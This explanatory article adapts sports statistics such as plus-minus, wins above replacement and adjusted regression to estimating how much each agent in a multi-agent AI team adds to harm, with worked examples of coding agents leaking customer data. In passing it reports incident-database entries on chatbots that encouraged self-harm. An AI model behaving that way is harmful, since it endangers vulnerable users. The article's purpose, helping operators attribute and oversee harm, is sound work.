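# Measuring each AI agent's contribution to harm when only the team's outcome is scored

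## Why a team's score does not show which agent caused the harm

Many AI systems now consist of several agents that work on one task and deliver one result. In software, one agent may plan a change, another write the code and a third review it before release. The people who run such a team often score only the result, for example by checking whether the new feature exposes customer data. A bad score does not show which of the three agents made the leak more likely. Sports analysts have worked on the same kind of problem for decades, because they have to rate individual players from team results, and methods for AI teams can build on theirs.

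Teams of AI agents are still fairly new. The Gradient Institute consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework it wrote for Australia's industry department. Few of those companies had deliberately connected agents with one another. The main exception was coding, where a lead agent hands sub-tasks to worker agents that run in parallel.

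An *agent* is a model together with its instructions, tools and role. Replacing the model with a newer version, or letting a reviewer run the code as well as read it, creates a different agent for measurement purposes. An *episode* is one run of a team on one task, ending in one score for the whole team. The *lineup* is the set of agents that took part. The *harm rate* is the number of episodes per 100 that were scored as harmful. An agent's *contribution* is how much its presence changes the harm rate, relative to a stated comparison. A positive contribution means more harm.

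Suppose that the coder, working from the planner's plans, writes a data leak into 15 of every 100 features. The reviewer catches nine of these, so the team's harm rate is 6 per 100. Another reviewer in the same role would catch twelve, for a harm rate of 3. The present reviewer's contribution to harm is therefore +3 per 100 compared with that substitute and −9 compared with having no reviewer. Both figures are correct, so a contribution means very little unless the comparison is stated. Someone who sees only the team's rate of 6 per 100 could not work out either figure.

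Testing each agent alone does not solve this problem. The coder's solo test would show 15 leaks per 100 whichever reviewer it later works with, but the number that reaches customers is 15, 6 or 3 depending on the rest of the team. The reviewer has no solo result until someone supplies code for it to review, and its catch rate on crude, planted leaks may not carry over to the subtler ones this coder writes. Errors also pass from one agent to the next. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. They add that agents that are safe individually do not necessarily make a safe team.

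Dividing the harm equally does no better. The team has six harmful episodes per 100, so an equal split assigns two to each of the three agents. That includes the reviewer, even though the team would have had nine more harmful episodes without it. Equal shares can never be negative, so they cannot show that an agent prevents harm. They also shrink whenever the operator adds another agent, even one that does nothing.

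### Three questions about the same harm

Someone who asks which agent caused the harm may want to know what caused it in this episode, how much an agent changes the harm rate on average, or who deserves the blame. These questions can have different answers. The average effect is the main subject here because it bears most directly on whether to keep or replace an agent.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) uses a lawsuit to distinguish a cause's average effect from its role in a single case. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and then that it had caused the disease in the individual cases (specific causation). The court held that they had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg,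 though it was willing to consider it for 80 mg. It also found that the plaintiffs in the two test cases could not establish specific causation.

Finding the cause in a single case is harder, and more data does not remove the difficulty. A woman deciding whether to take the drug needs to know the probability of diabetes with it and without it, and good data on comparable patients can supply both. If she has already taken the drug and developed diabetes, finding out whether the drug caused it requires knowing what would have happened had she not taken it, which nobody can observe. Dawid and Musio argue that such questions need counterfactual reasoning, and that data will generally put only upper and lower bounds on the probability that the drug was the cause.

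The two reviewers show how wide such bounds can be. Six leaks per 100 get past the present reviewer, and three would get past its substitute. If those three are among the six, the choice of reviewer made the difference in half of the harmful episodes. If they are three other leaks, which the present reviewer catches, the choice made the difference in all six. The harm rates are the same in both cases. So even if the operator knew the contribution of +3 exactly, the probability that the choice of reviewer caused the harm in a given harmful episode could lie anywhere between one half and one. Narrowing that range takes other evidence, such as a transcript or a rerun. For the same reason, an agent that lowers the overall harm rate can still cause a particular disaster.

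Averages can also mislead because of what statisticians call confounding. Dawid and Musio describe a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients, which makes that treatment look worse than it is. Similarly, if an operator sends the hardest tasks to the best coding agent, that agent will appear in a disproportionately large share of harmful episodes.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* starts from causation and adds degrees of responsibility and blame. Blame also takes into account what an agent knew. An agent's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that agent did. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five votes must switch before any single vote decides the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, the responsibility of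 each voter in the majority is 1. If three reviewers all approve a leaky release when only a majority was needed, each has responsibility 1/2, although no single reviewer could have stopped the release by voting the other way.

An agent's *degree of blame* is, roughly, its expected responsibility given what it knew, or should have known, before acting. In the paper's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, which a moral judgement would need.

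When an AI agent causes harm, the question of blame soon turns to people. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be accountable for every agent. A reviewer agent working from a wrong specification may raise the harm rate. That gives the operator good reason to change the agent's setup, but the fault lies with whoever wrote the specification.

### Attribution within and across organisations

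Reid and colleagues use *attribution* to mean tracing an outcome back to the agents that caused it and to their principals, the people or organisations on whose authority they act. Attribution is a matter of keeping records when there is only one agent. With several, investigators may fail to find the agent that caused the outcome. Even if they find it, they may be unable to connect it to an accountable principal, for instance because several principals' agents share one service account.

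Even when a single company runs the whole team, the search for the responsible agent can fail in three ways. The logs may have gaps. The logs may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from the interaction of many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this last case diffuse causation and say the harm is then attributable only to the participating agents as a group. In their travel assistant example, which comes close to this case, a chatbot passes on a contractor's request accurately but without a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent fills in those details with assumptions that are usually right, but the contractor ends up with a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues recommend better record-keeping for the other two failures, which seems optimistic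 when the log is already complete.

These problems interfere less with estimating an agent's average effect. At its simplest, the estimate needs only a list of which agents took part in each episode and the episode's score, so nobody has to find a decisive step. But an accurate list is hard to keep when a team spans several organisations. Each company logs its own agents, and nobody can combine the logs without shared infrastructure. Companies also can't inspect how their partners have built or configured their agents. If a partner changes the model behind its agent without telling the others, their records will list a different agent under the same name.

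Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system, a common log that reveals tampering, and records that each participant signs. A signature commits the participant to the accuracy of the record, but it does not prove that the action took place. The open internet lacks even these measures, because no body has the standing to issue identities to every agent, and an agent that behaves badly can return under a new identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

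### What carries over from sport

In hockey, a player's *plus-minus* is the number of goals the player's team scores minus the number it concedes while the player is on the ice. Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2013), in *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression*, point out that every player on the ice receives one unit of credit or blame for a goal, so a player's total depends heavily on teammates and opponents. Plus-minus is again equal division, but summed over many different lineups.

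Basketball uses the same statistic, with points instead of goals, and it has the same weakness. *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* (Terner and Franks, 2020) explains that a weaker player who often shares the floor with a stronger one benefits from the stronger one's play. Analysts address this with *adjusted plus-minus*, a regression that estimates each player's effect while holding the others on the court constant.

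The same distortion can make one of two equally good agents look more harmful. Suppose two equally good coders work with the two reviewers from before, whose teams have harm rates of 6 and 3 per 100 episodes. The first coder works with the weaker reviewer in 80 of every 100 episodes, and the second in only 20, so their harm rates are 5.4 and 3.6 per 100. Raw plus-minus is the average outcome with an agent present minus the average without it. By this measure, the first coder appears to add 1.8 harmful episodes per 100, even though the entire difference comes from the reviewers.

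Baseball's *wins above replacement* expresses a player's worth as the number of games his team wins beyond what it would win with a replacement, the typical player readily available to take his place. Baumer, Jensen and Matthews (2015), in *openWAR*, give the example of the hitter Miguel Cabrera, who was worth about seven wins. If he were injured, his team should drop about seven games in the standings over a full season. They also complain that the press reported his 2012 figure of 6.9 as a known quantity, although it was an estimate and the popular versions of the statistic came without a margin of error.

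For AI teams, agents correspond to players, episodes to *stints* (stretches of basketball without substitutions), and the harm score to the scoring margin. In the simplest case, the harm score is 1 for a harmful episode and 0 for a harmless one. The analogy is imperfect, and three of the differences affect the methods.

When a team of AI agents causes harm, there is no opposing team to measure it against. The basketball regression codes home players as +1 and away players as −1, so every stint compares one group with another. Baumer and colleagues go further and assume that the defence loses exactly as much run value as the offence gains in each play. If a team of software agents leaks customer data, no rival team gains a matching amount. The agents' contributions therefore don't have to add up to zero against an opponent's, and the analyst has to choose a comparison that sets what counts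 as a contribution of zero.

Harm is also much rarer than points, which makes hockey a closer parallel. Gramacy and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis of around 800,000 hockey shifts, in which fewer than 2% contained a goal, so a few scoring shifts dominated the estimates. They instead dropped the scoreless shifts and analyzed which team scored each of 18,154 goals. Even then, most of the 1,467 players did not stand out measurably from the rest. Researchers studying harm cannot drop the harmless episodes in the same way because, without an opposing team, all the remaining episodes would have the same outcome and there would be nothing to compare them with.

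An operator can run the same task again with the same planner, the same coder and a different reviewer, whereas a sports league cannot replay a season with one player exchanged. The operator can also copy an agent and put it into many teams at once. Copies share the same flaws, however, so ten copies of one reviewer do not amount to ten independent reviewers. A team that starts twice from exactly the same state can also finish differently, so the operator has to repeat each version often enough to compare rates of harm.

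## Choosing the comparison: no agent, an average agent or a replacement

The reviewer agent in the earlier example contributed −9 harmful episodes per 100 compared with having no reviewer, and +3 compared with its substitute. It can also be compared with the average reviewer. Suppose the operator uses four reviewers equally often with the same coder, and their teams have harm rates of 3, 6, 7 and 8 per 100. The average is 6, which is also the rate for this reviewer's team, so its contribution compared with the average reviewer is zero.

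*Tripod* (2020), an essay on baselines in baseball statistics, advises analysts to decide what they want to measure before choosing a baseline. An operator deciding whether to have a reviewer at all should compare the reviewer with an empty role. An operator ranking the reviewers already in use can compare each with their average. An operator deciding whether to withdraw a particular reviewer should compare it with the *replacement agent*, the readily available substitute that would fill the role.

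Comparing an agent with an empty role is useful only if the team can function without that agent. If the operator removes the coder, the team writes no features and leaks no data, so every coder, however careful, looks harmful by comparison.

An average is easy to calculate, but it depends on which agents are in use. If the operator retired the reviewers with rates of 7 and 8, the average would fall to 4.5. The contribution of the reviewer with a rate of 6 would then rise from 0 to +1.5, even though that reviewer had not changed.

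### Why baseball uses a replacement player

Baseball analysts measure players against the average for some purposes, but FanGraphs' *Why Replacement Level?* gives the statistics website's main reason for preferring a replacement. An average baseline penalises a slightly below-average regular more than a poor player who rarely plays. In 2012 Zack Cozart batted 600 times and finished 8.1 runs below average, while Danny Worth batted only 90 times and finished 2.9 runs below. Cozart was the better hitter per appearance, but his total was worse because he played so much more. With these figures, Cozart overtakes Worth once the baseline is lowered to about one run per 100 appearances below average.

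The other reason is that average players are fairly rare and can be expensive, according to *WAR Explained*, a guide from Baseball-Reference, the other main site that publishes wins above replacement (WAR). When a star is injured, his stand-in is usually much worse than average. FanGraphs still considers average a sensible baseline for some questions, such as whether a part-time player has done well enough to deserve a larger role.

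The supply argument is weaker for AI agents because an operator can copy a safe agent, whereas good shortstops are scarce. Cost, speed or rules about where data may go can still prevent the operator from using it. But the replacement may well be safer than the average agent in use, whereas in baseball it is worse than average almost by definition. The substitute reviewer here, for example, has a rate of 3 against an average of 6.

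### How baseball sets replacement level

Tom Tango, whose 2008 model FanGraphs adopted, defined replacement level as the talent a team could get for the minimum salary or for very little in a trade. Turning that definition into a number takes judgement. In 2013 FanGraphs and Baseball-Reference agreed that a team of replacement players would win 29.4% of its games, or about 48 in a 162-game season. An average team wins half its games, so across 30 teams the difference is 30 × 162 × (0.500 − 0.294), or about 1,000 wins. The two sites therefore distribute 1,000 wins above replacement over the 2,430 games of a full season. *Comparing wins above replacement across baseball history* (Doane, 2026) still uses this level, adding 0.206 wins per team for each game and assigning 57% of them to batting and 43% to pitching.

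Before 2013, Baseball-Reference set replacement level at .320 and FanGraphs set it at about .265, so their figures for long careers looked very different. The pitcher Jack Morris was worth 39.3 wins on Baseball-Reference and 56.9 on FanGraphs. FanGraphs' *Unifying Replacement Level* attributes that gap to the baselines, but they seem to explain only about half of it. *Adjustment to WAR Replacement Level* (2013), Baseball-Reference's announcement of the change, still reports a gap of nine wins for Morris under the common level.

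FanGraphs checked the number in two ways. It first looked at 24 position players whom teams had picked up cheaply that winter. Over two seasons and more than 10,000 plate appearances, they had produced almost exactly zero wins above replacement under the old, lower baseline, so they would fall somewhat below the new one. FanGraphs also found that 627 of the 628 players with at least 6,000 career plate appearances were above the new level, which suggests that teams do not keep players below it for long. Both results are compatible with a range of values around .294. Baumer and colleagues call the choice ad hoc and suspect its main attraction was a round number.

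Baumer and colleagues' own system, openWAR, derives the replacement level from the size of the league. Thirty teams with 25 roster places each have 750 places in total. The system gives 390 of them to the position players with the most plate appearances and 360 to the pitchers who faced the most batters. Everyone else counts as a replacement, which in 2012 meant 534 of 1,284 players.

They then give each player a "shadow", an imaginary replacement with the same amount of playing time. If replacements are two runs worse than average per 100 plate appearances, the shadow of a player with 600 appearances is 12 runs below average. A player who is 30 runs above average is 42 runs above his shadow. Ten runs are worth about one win, so he has 4.2 wins above replacement.

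openWAR also comes with margins of error. Baumer and colleagues simulated 3,500 versions of the 2012 season by drawing plate appearances at random from those that had taken place. Mike Trout came out at 8.57 wins above replacement, with a 95% interval from 5.81 to 11.27, and Miguel Cabrera at 7.52, with an interval from 4.31 to 10.49. Cabrera finished ahead in nearly 32% of the simulated seasons. FanGraphs and Baseball-Reference had put Trout more than three wins ahead. On openWAR's figures Trout probably had the better season, but an analyst who said so would have about a one in three chance of being wrong.

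These intervals cover the luck in a season's plays but not the choice of baseline, which can matter a good deal. openWAR's total for 2012 was 1,166 wins, and Baumer and colleagues could reduce it to about 1,000 by counting more players as replacements. *nflWAR* (2018), a similar system for American football, tries two definitions of a replacement quarterback. The first counted 25 of the 71 quarterbacks in 2017 as replacements and the second counted 39. Quarterbacks' values were generally lower under the second definition, probably because some who began the season as backups played better than the starters. An operator with two plausible replacement agents should likewise calculate the contribution against both.

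### A baseline does not divide the team's score

Baseball analysts can value each player's contribution before comparing it with a replacement's, because the game is recorded play by play. openWAR first values each plate appearance by the runs that scored plus the change in the runs the team could expect in the rest of the inning. It adjusts for the ballpark and for the advantage batters have against pitchers who throw with the opposite hand. Runners get credit for advancing further than usual, and the batter gets the rest. On the fielding team, the pitcher takes all the blame for a home run. If the batter hits the ball to a spot where fielders make an out 90% of the time, the fielders take 90% of the blame and the pitcher 10%.

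Even with such records, analysts who agree on a baseline disagree about how much of a team's defence to credit to one player. Under the common baseline, FanGraphs credited B.J. Upton with 10.7 wins for 2010 to 2012, while Baseball-Reference credited him with 7.3. FanGraphs rated him an average fielder, while Baseball-Reference rated him a poor one. When Baseball-Reference treated him as an average fielder, its figure rose to 10.6.

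Baseball analysts use hundreds of thousands of plays to estimate how much each kind of play usually contributes. The operator of a team of AI agents may have a log of every action, but has no similar table showing how much each kind of action usually adds to the chance of a leak. Wins above replacement therefore gives AI teams a baseline but no way to split the team's score among the agents. The operator has to estimate each agent's contribution another way, such as by running a regression on many lineups or rerunning the team with one agent changed.

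The value of a replacement also depends on how much of the team the operator replaces. In *Introducing Grid WAR*, Brill and Wyner (2024) use a winning percentage of .428 for a team with a replacement starting pitcher and average teammates, compared with .294 for a team of only replacements. They chose .428 to make their totals match those of FanGraphs, so it is not an independent measurement.

The effects of replacing each agent separately may not add up to the effect of replacing them together. In the earlier example, the coder leaks data in 15 of every 100 features and the reviewer misses 40% of the leaks, so the harm rate is 6 per 100 features. Replacing only the coder with one that leaks data in 10 of every 100 features would lower the rate to 4, and replacing only the reviewer with one that misses 20% of leaks would lower it to 3. These separate reductions add up to 5, but making both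 replacements would lower the rate by 4, to 2, if the new reviewer still missed 20% of the new coder's leaks.

### Converting from average to replacement

Baseball-Reference calculates a player's value in two steps: the player compared with the average, plus the average compared with the replacement. For harm this becomes a subtraction:

*contribution against replacement = agent's contribution against average − replacement's contribution against average*

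Suppose an agent contributes −0.5 harmful episodes per 100 relative to an average agent, and its replacement contributes +1.0. The agent's contribution relative to the replacement is −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5 per 100. Over 2,000 episodes, using this agent instead of the replacement avoids an expected 30 harmful episodes, provided that the replacement would have had the same tasks and teammates.

Uncertainty in the replacement's figure adds to the uncertainty in the difference between the two agents. If the standard errors are 0.4 for the agent and 0.6 for the replacement, and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.7. The 95% interval for the number of harmful episodes avoided then runs from about 2 to 58. Operators often have little data on a replacement they have not yet used, so its standard error may well be the larger of the two.

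Both figures also have to count harmful episodes, not individual mistakes. Brill and Wyner make the same point about pitchers, who can lose a game only once. In 2014 Max Scherzer pitched five excellent games and one in which he gave up ten runs. The standard method averages over all six, so the bad game cut his value from about 2 wins to about half a win. Brill and Wyner put his value at about 1.5 wins. Similarly, ten leaks left by a coder count as one harmful episode if they are all in one feature, but as ten if each is in a different feature.

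The choice between an average and a replacement can change which agent looks best. In the invented example below, the two coders share a replacement and the reviewer has a different one. The average for each agent is taken over its role.

| | Coder A | Coder B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Contribution per 100, against average | −0.5 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Replacement per 100, against average | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
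| Contribution per 100, against replacement | −1.5 | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| Total, against average | −10 | −12 | −20 |
| Total, against replacement | −30 | −16 | −4 |

Coder B is 2.5 per 100 better than coder A under either baseline, because the same number is subtracted from both. Changing a common baseline doesn't change how agents rank per episode, but it can change how their totals rank. Moving the baseline by 1 per 100 shifts coder A's total by 20 episodes and coder B's by 4. As a result, B has avoided more harm than A when both are compared with the average agent, but less when both are compared with the replacement.

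If each role has its own replacement, the agents' order per episode can also change. Reviewer C looks better than coder A when both are compared with the average agent, but worse when they are compared with their replacements, because a reviewer nearly as good as C is readily available. The order of all three agents' totals is reversed.

*nflWAR* sets separate replacement levels for different tasks within one position. A running back who seldom carries the ball but often catches passes counts as replacement-level for running but not for receiving. Similarly, a model that works as a planner in some episodes and a coder in others needs a separate replacement for each role.

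The figure to use when deciding whether to keep an agent is its contribution per 100 episodes, measured against the replacement. Totals are more informative in baseball because better players generally get more playing time, but an operator may have given coder A 2,000 episodes only because it was cheap.

### Choosing a replacement agent

The operator should begin with what would happen if the agent were withdrawn. Often no single newcomer would take over all its work. Tango on Baseball, an archive of analysts' discussions, describes "chaining" in ice hockey. When the best of six defenders is injured, the other five play more and a seventh comes in for limited minutes, so the true substitute is a mixture of six players. If an operator would divide a withdrawn coder's tasks among the coders it already runs, it should compare the withdrawn coder with that mixture. The comparison can be simpler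 in software than in hockey, because the second-best coder may be able to take all the tasks.

The replacement should have the same role, tools and permissions as the agent it would replace. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of its access. A reviewer that cannot release code will cause fewer bad releases than one that can, whichever model it runs on. Instructions are harder to hold constant, since wording that suits one model may not suit another. If the operator would rewrite them for the new model, the replacement should be tested with the rewritten version.

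The record also needs an exact model version and a date, because AI companies change the substitutes they recommend for retired models. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, and now recommends gpt-6.1-sol in its place. Earlier in the year it recommended gpt-5.5, according to a reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The developer who started the thread asked which version a general name such as "gpt-5-mini" would point to after the shutdown, and that uncertainty is a good reason to avoid such names in a record. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a model dated October 2025 as the recommended replacement for Claude 1.0, which was retired in November 2024, so nobody could have switched to that replacement at the time.

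A company's suggested replacement is only a starting point, because the operator may prefer another supplier's model, and a model that suits most customers may be less safe in this role. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test the replacement on their own tasks before switching. It is also best to choose the replacement before seeing the agent's results, because a bad enough replacement would make almost any agent look good.

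The choice of replacement also depends on how quickly the operator needs one. In a hypothetical from Baseball Prospectus, the Yankees' catcher Jorge Posada tears a hamstring less than an hour before a game, and the team has to use John Flaherty, who is below replacement level by most definitions. With a few days it could call someone up from the minor leagues, and with a few months it could sign someone better. *Replacement Level*, a wiki article on the competing definitions, calls a standard that rises in this way "progressive". For an agent that may have to be shut off within minutes, the replacement is whatever the operator has already set up. A planned change leaves time to compare several candidates, since Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model and OpenAI normally gives six months for generally available ones.

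### When the available models improve, or none is safe

*The Force Behind Baseball's Rising Tide* (Carleton, 2025) reports that replacement-level hitters and pitchers both get better over time. AI models improve much faster. Suppose a team with its present coder has a steady rate of 4 harmful episodes per 100. In January, the best available substitute would give a rate of 5, so the coder's contribution is −1. By December, a new model would give a rate of 2, so the contribution is +2. The coder is as harmful as before, but keeping it now results in two more harmful episodes per 100 than replacing it would.

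An operator needs two baselines to decide whether to keep an agent and to track whether the agent itself has changed. The first is the current replacement, and the second is a fixed one, such as January's substitute. Without the fixed one, the operator can easily mistake a new baseline for a change in performance. In baseball, a 2013 change of baseline cut Luis Aparicio's career value on FanGraphs from 63.5 wins to 49.3, decades after he had stopped playing. A fixed baseline is difficult to keep when the supplier retires the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. If the model has downloadable weights, the operator can keep a copy.

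An agent can compare well with its replacement and still be unsafe. If 8 of every 100 features leak data with a team's current coder and 10 would with the best substitute, the coder's contribution to harm is −2, even though 8 features still leak. If every available coder has the same flaw and leaks data equally often, each one's contribution is zero against both the average and the replacement, so neither comparison would reveal the flaw.

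An operator can leave a role empty, give the task to a person or stop running the team, whereas a baseball team has to field nine players. When every substitute agent is unsafe, the agent should be compared with those options, and the operator needs a limit on the team's harm rate that does not depend on how bad the other available agents are.

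## Estimating each agent's effect from episode records

An operator that has chosen a replacement agent can often estimate the other agents' contributions without running new tests, if it has records of past episodes in which the lineup varied. The calculation is an ordinary regression that runs in a few seconds, so most of the work is getting the records right.

### What to record

The data form a table with one row per episode. Each row gives the date, the agents in the lineup with their exact versions and roles, the type of task, and the outcome. Harmless episodes and episodes that stopped early also need rows. If a reviewer blocks a leaky release, the episode ends without harm, and leaving it out would hide the main benefit of having that reviewer.

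Sports analysts build the same kind of table. *Lecture 4*, a university lecture on adjusted plus-minus, explains how to split a basketball game's log at every substitution, so that each stretch between substitutions becomes a row. Macdonald (2010), in *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players*, started with 990,861 hockey shifts and kept 798,214. He removed shifts in which one team had extra players or no goalkeeper, and shifts where the log listed an impossible number of players. Collecting and managing the data took him longer than anything else. An operator can run similar checks on episode records. For example, an episode with two planners or no coder is probably a logging error.

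Standard logging formats already have fields for much of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for monitoring software, includes an agent's name, version and instructions. The instructions field is optional, but the operator should switch it on, because an agent with new instructions counts as a different agent. The standard also has separate fields for the model requested (such as "gpt-4") and the model that produced the response ("gpt-4-0613"), and the second is the one to use.

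Researchers may be able to reconstruct lineups that nobody logged. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) reconstructs them from video for basketball games between 1984 and 1996. Transcripts could serve the same purpose for AI teams, but they may not show which version of a model was running.

The operator should record both the lineup it assigned at the start and the agents that actually took part. If a lead agent calls a second reviewer only when the code looks risky, the second reviewer will appear mostly in dangerous episodes and so look harmful. The task type should also be something the operator knew before the run. The number of files changed is a poor choice because it partly depends on what the agents did.

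The operator also has to measure harm the same way for every lineup. If the operator learns of leaks mainly from the team's own reviewer, a more observant reviewer will give its team a worse record. Leaks that surface late cause a similar problem, because those from older episodes have had more time to be found. Counting only the leaks found within a fixed period, such as 30 days after each episode, removes that difference.

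A record of whether the task succeeded is not enough to estimate an agent's effect on harm. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audited a team of medical agents and found that some agents improved the team's diagnostic accuracy while lowering its score for ethical behaviour.

### Why a file of incidents is not enough

Suppose an operator has four coding agents, A, B, C and R, where R is the replacement. Two agents share the work on each feature, and all four have the same role. An episode counts as harmful if the finished feature leaks data. These are the records for 1,000 episodes:

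| Lineup | Episodes | Harmful | Harm rate per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+B | 400 | 32 | 8 |
| A+R | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| B+R | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| C+R | 400 | 8 | 2 |

A file of incidents would contain only the 52 harmful episodes. A+R and C+R would each appear in it eight times, although A+R leaked data at four times C+R's rate per episode.

Public databases of AI incidents have this problem on a larger scale. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count doesn't separate how often people report incidents, how widely they use the system and how often it does harm per use. The count can also mislead because one entry can cover many users. In one database, they found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They put the number of cases covered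 by those entries at two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Three composite entries seem to account for most of the increase.

Raaj and McGregor (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat driverless cars as an exception because mandatory reporting makes it possible to calculate incidents per distance travelled. Even for cars, crash reports alone are not enough to calculate that rate. When the US road-safety regulator NHTSA first released its crash data, it warned that it had not adjusted the figures for miles travelled, which only the manufacturers knew. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* notes that deepfakes have no agreed unit to count. The operator of an AI team is better placed because it starts every episode and can count them.

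The operator can still lose that advantage by choosing which logs to keep based on how each run ended. OpenTelemetry describes a method called tail sampling, in which the software decides after a run whether to keep its log. One possible rule it gives is "always keep runs with an error". Suppose the operator keeps every harmful episode and one in ten of the harmless ones. A+B would then have 32 harmful episodes and about 37 harmless ones, so its harm rate would appear to be 46 per 100 instead of 8. Counting each harmless episode that was kept ten times would correct this.

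A rule based on technical errors is harder to correct for, because a feature can leak data without any error message. The rule would then throw away most of the harmful episodes along with the harmless ones. The simplest solution is to keep the one-line row for every episode, even if old transcripts have to be deleted.

### From raw to adjusted plus-minus

Of the 500 episodes with B, 36 were harmful, a rate of 7.2 per 100. Of the 500 without B, 16 were harmful, a rate of 3.2 per 100. B's raw plus-minus is the difference, +4.0 per 100. Its standard error is only 1.4, so an operator might well conclude that B is dangerous.

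But B worked with A in 80% of its episodes. A appears in 20% of the episodes without B, while C, which has the safest record, appears in the other 80%. A fair comparison would replace B and keep its partner the same. The records contain one such comparison, between A+B and A+R. Both have a rate of 8 per 100, so replacing B with R made no difference.

A regression makes all such comparisons at once. Ilardi (2007), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus*, notes that epidemiologists use the same kind of model to separate the cancer risks of smoking, asbestos and radon in people exposed to more than one of them. For a team of agents, the linear form is:

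*y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + γ₁z₁ + … + γₘzₘ + ε*

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful episode and 0 for a harmless one. Each *x* is an indicator for one agent, equal to 1 if the agent took part and 0 if it did not. The *z* terms are indicators for types of task, and *ε* is whatever the other terms don't explain. The coefficient *β₁* times 100 is the first agent's contribution per 100 episodes, with the rest of the team and the type of task held constant.

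R has no indicator because the analyst has to fix one agent's effect at zero. Every lineup in the example has two agents, so adding 1 to all four agents' effects and subtracting 2 from the intercept *β₀* would leave every predicted rate unchanged. With R's effect fixed at zero, each other coefficient measures an agent's contribution relative to R, the replacement, and the intercept gives the harm rate of a team with two copies of R. In a team with a planner, a coder and a reviewer, each role needs its own reference agent.

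In the example all the tasks are of one type, so there are no *z* terms. Writing *k* for the intercept and *a*, *b* and *c* for the three agents' effects, all per 100 episodes, gives one equation per lineup:

- A+B: *k + a + b* = 8
- A+R: *k + a* = 8
- B+R: *k + b* = 4
- C+R: *k + c* = 2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *b* = 0. The third then gives *k* = 4, the second gives *a* = 4, and the fourth gives *c* = −2.

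| Agent | Raw plus-minus | Adjusted effect against R | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5.6 | +4 | 2.4 | −0.7 to +8.7 |
| B | +4.0 | 0 | 3.0 | −5.9 to +5.9 |
| C | −5.3 | −2 | 3.7 | −9.2 to +5.2 |

B's raw figure of +4.0 came entirely from its teammates. A was present 60 percentage points more often with B than without it, which accounts for 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 of the 4.0. C was present 80 points less often, which accounts for the other 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

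The adjusted estimate does not clear B, however. It is the difference between two harm rates of 8%, one from 400 episodes and the other from 100, so its standard error is:

*√(0.08 × 0.92 / 400 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) = 0.030, or 3.0 per 100*

B could still plausibly add or prevent five harmful episodes per 100. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 episodes of A+R, and running 300 more would cut the standard error from 3.0 to about 1.9. Many statistics packages would report 2.5 instead of 3.0 because they assume by default that outcomes vary equally in every lineup. Outcomes scored 0 or 1 vary more where harm is more common, so the analyst should use "robust" standard errors.

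C's estimated effect has the largest standard error, although C+R has the most precisely measured rate. This is because C's effect is the difference between C+R and a team of two Rs, which the operator has never run. The estimate of 4 per 100 for that team depends on the other three lineups. If just one of the four harmful B+R episodes had been harmless, that estimate would have been 3, A's effect would have been +5 and C's would have been −1. Running 400 episodes with two copies of R would cut C's standard error to about 1.2.

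When there are several types of task, the *z* terms make the regression compare agents on similar work. Such controls can change the results a good deal. When Gramacy and colleagues added an indicator for each hockey team, many players who had stood out no longer did, because the team indicators absorbed their effects. An agent that handles only payment features may look harmful until the analyst controls for the type of task. But if no other agent handles payment features, the regression cannot separate the agent's effect from the task's.

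### Linear or logistic

In the linear form, an agent adds the same number of harmful episodes per 100 regardless of its teammates. This makes the coefficients easy to read, but it can produce impossible predictions. A team with two copies of C would have a predicted rate of 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, and replacing either copy with a slightly safer agent would make the prediction negative.

Logistic regression avoids this by working with the odds of harm, the number of harmful episodes for each harmless one. If *p* is the probability of harm, the logistic form is:

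*ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + γ₁z₁ + … + γₘzₘ*

A coefficient is now a change in the logarithm of the odds of harm. Raising *e* to the power of the coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which those odds change when the agent acts instead of its replacement. In the example, A's coefficient is 0.74, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.1, so A roughly doubles the odds. C's odds ratio is 0.49. B's is 1, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 2.2, so B's effect might be anywhere from roughly halving the odds to roughly doubling them.

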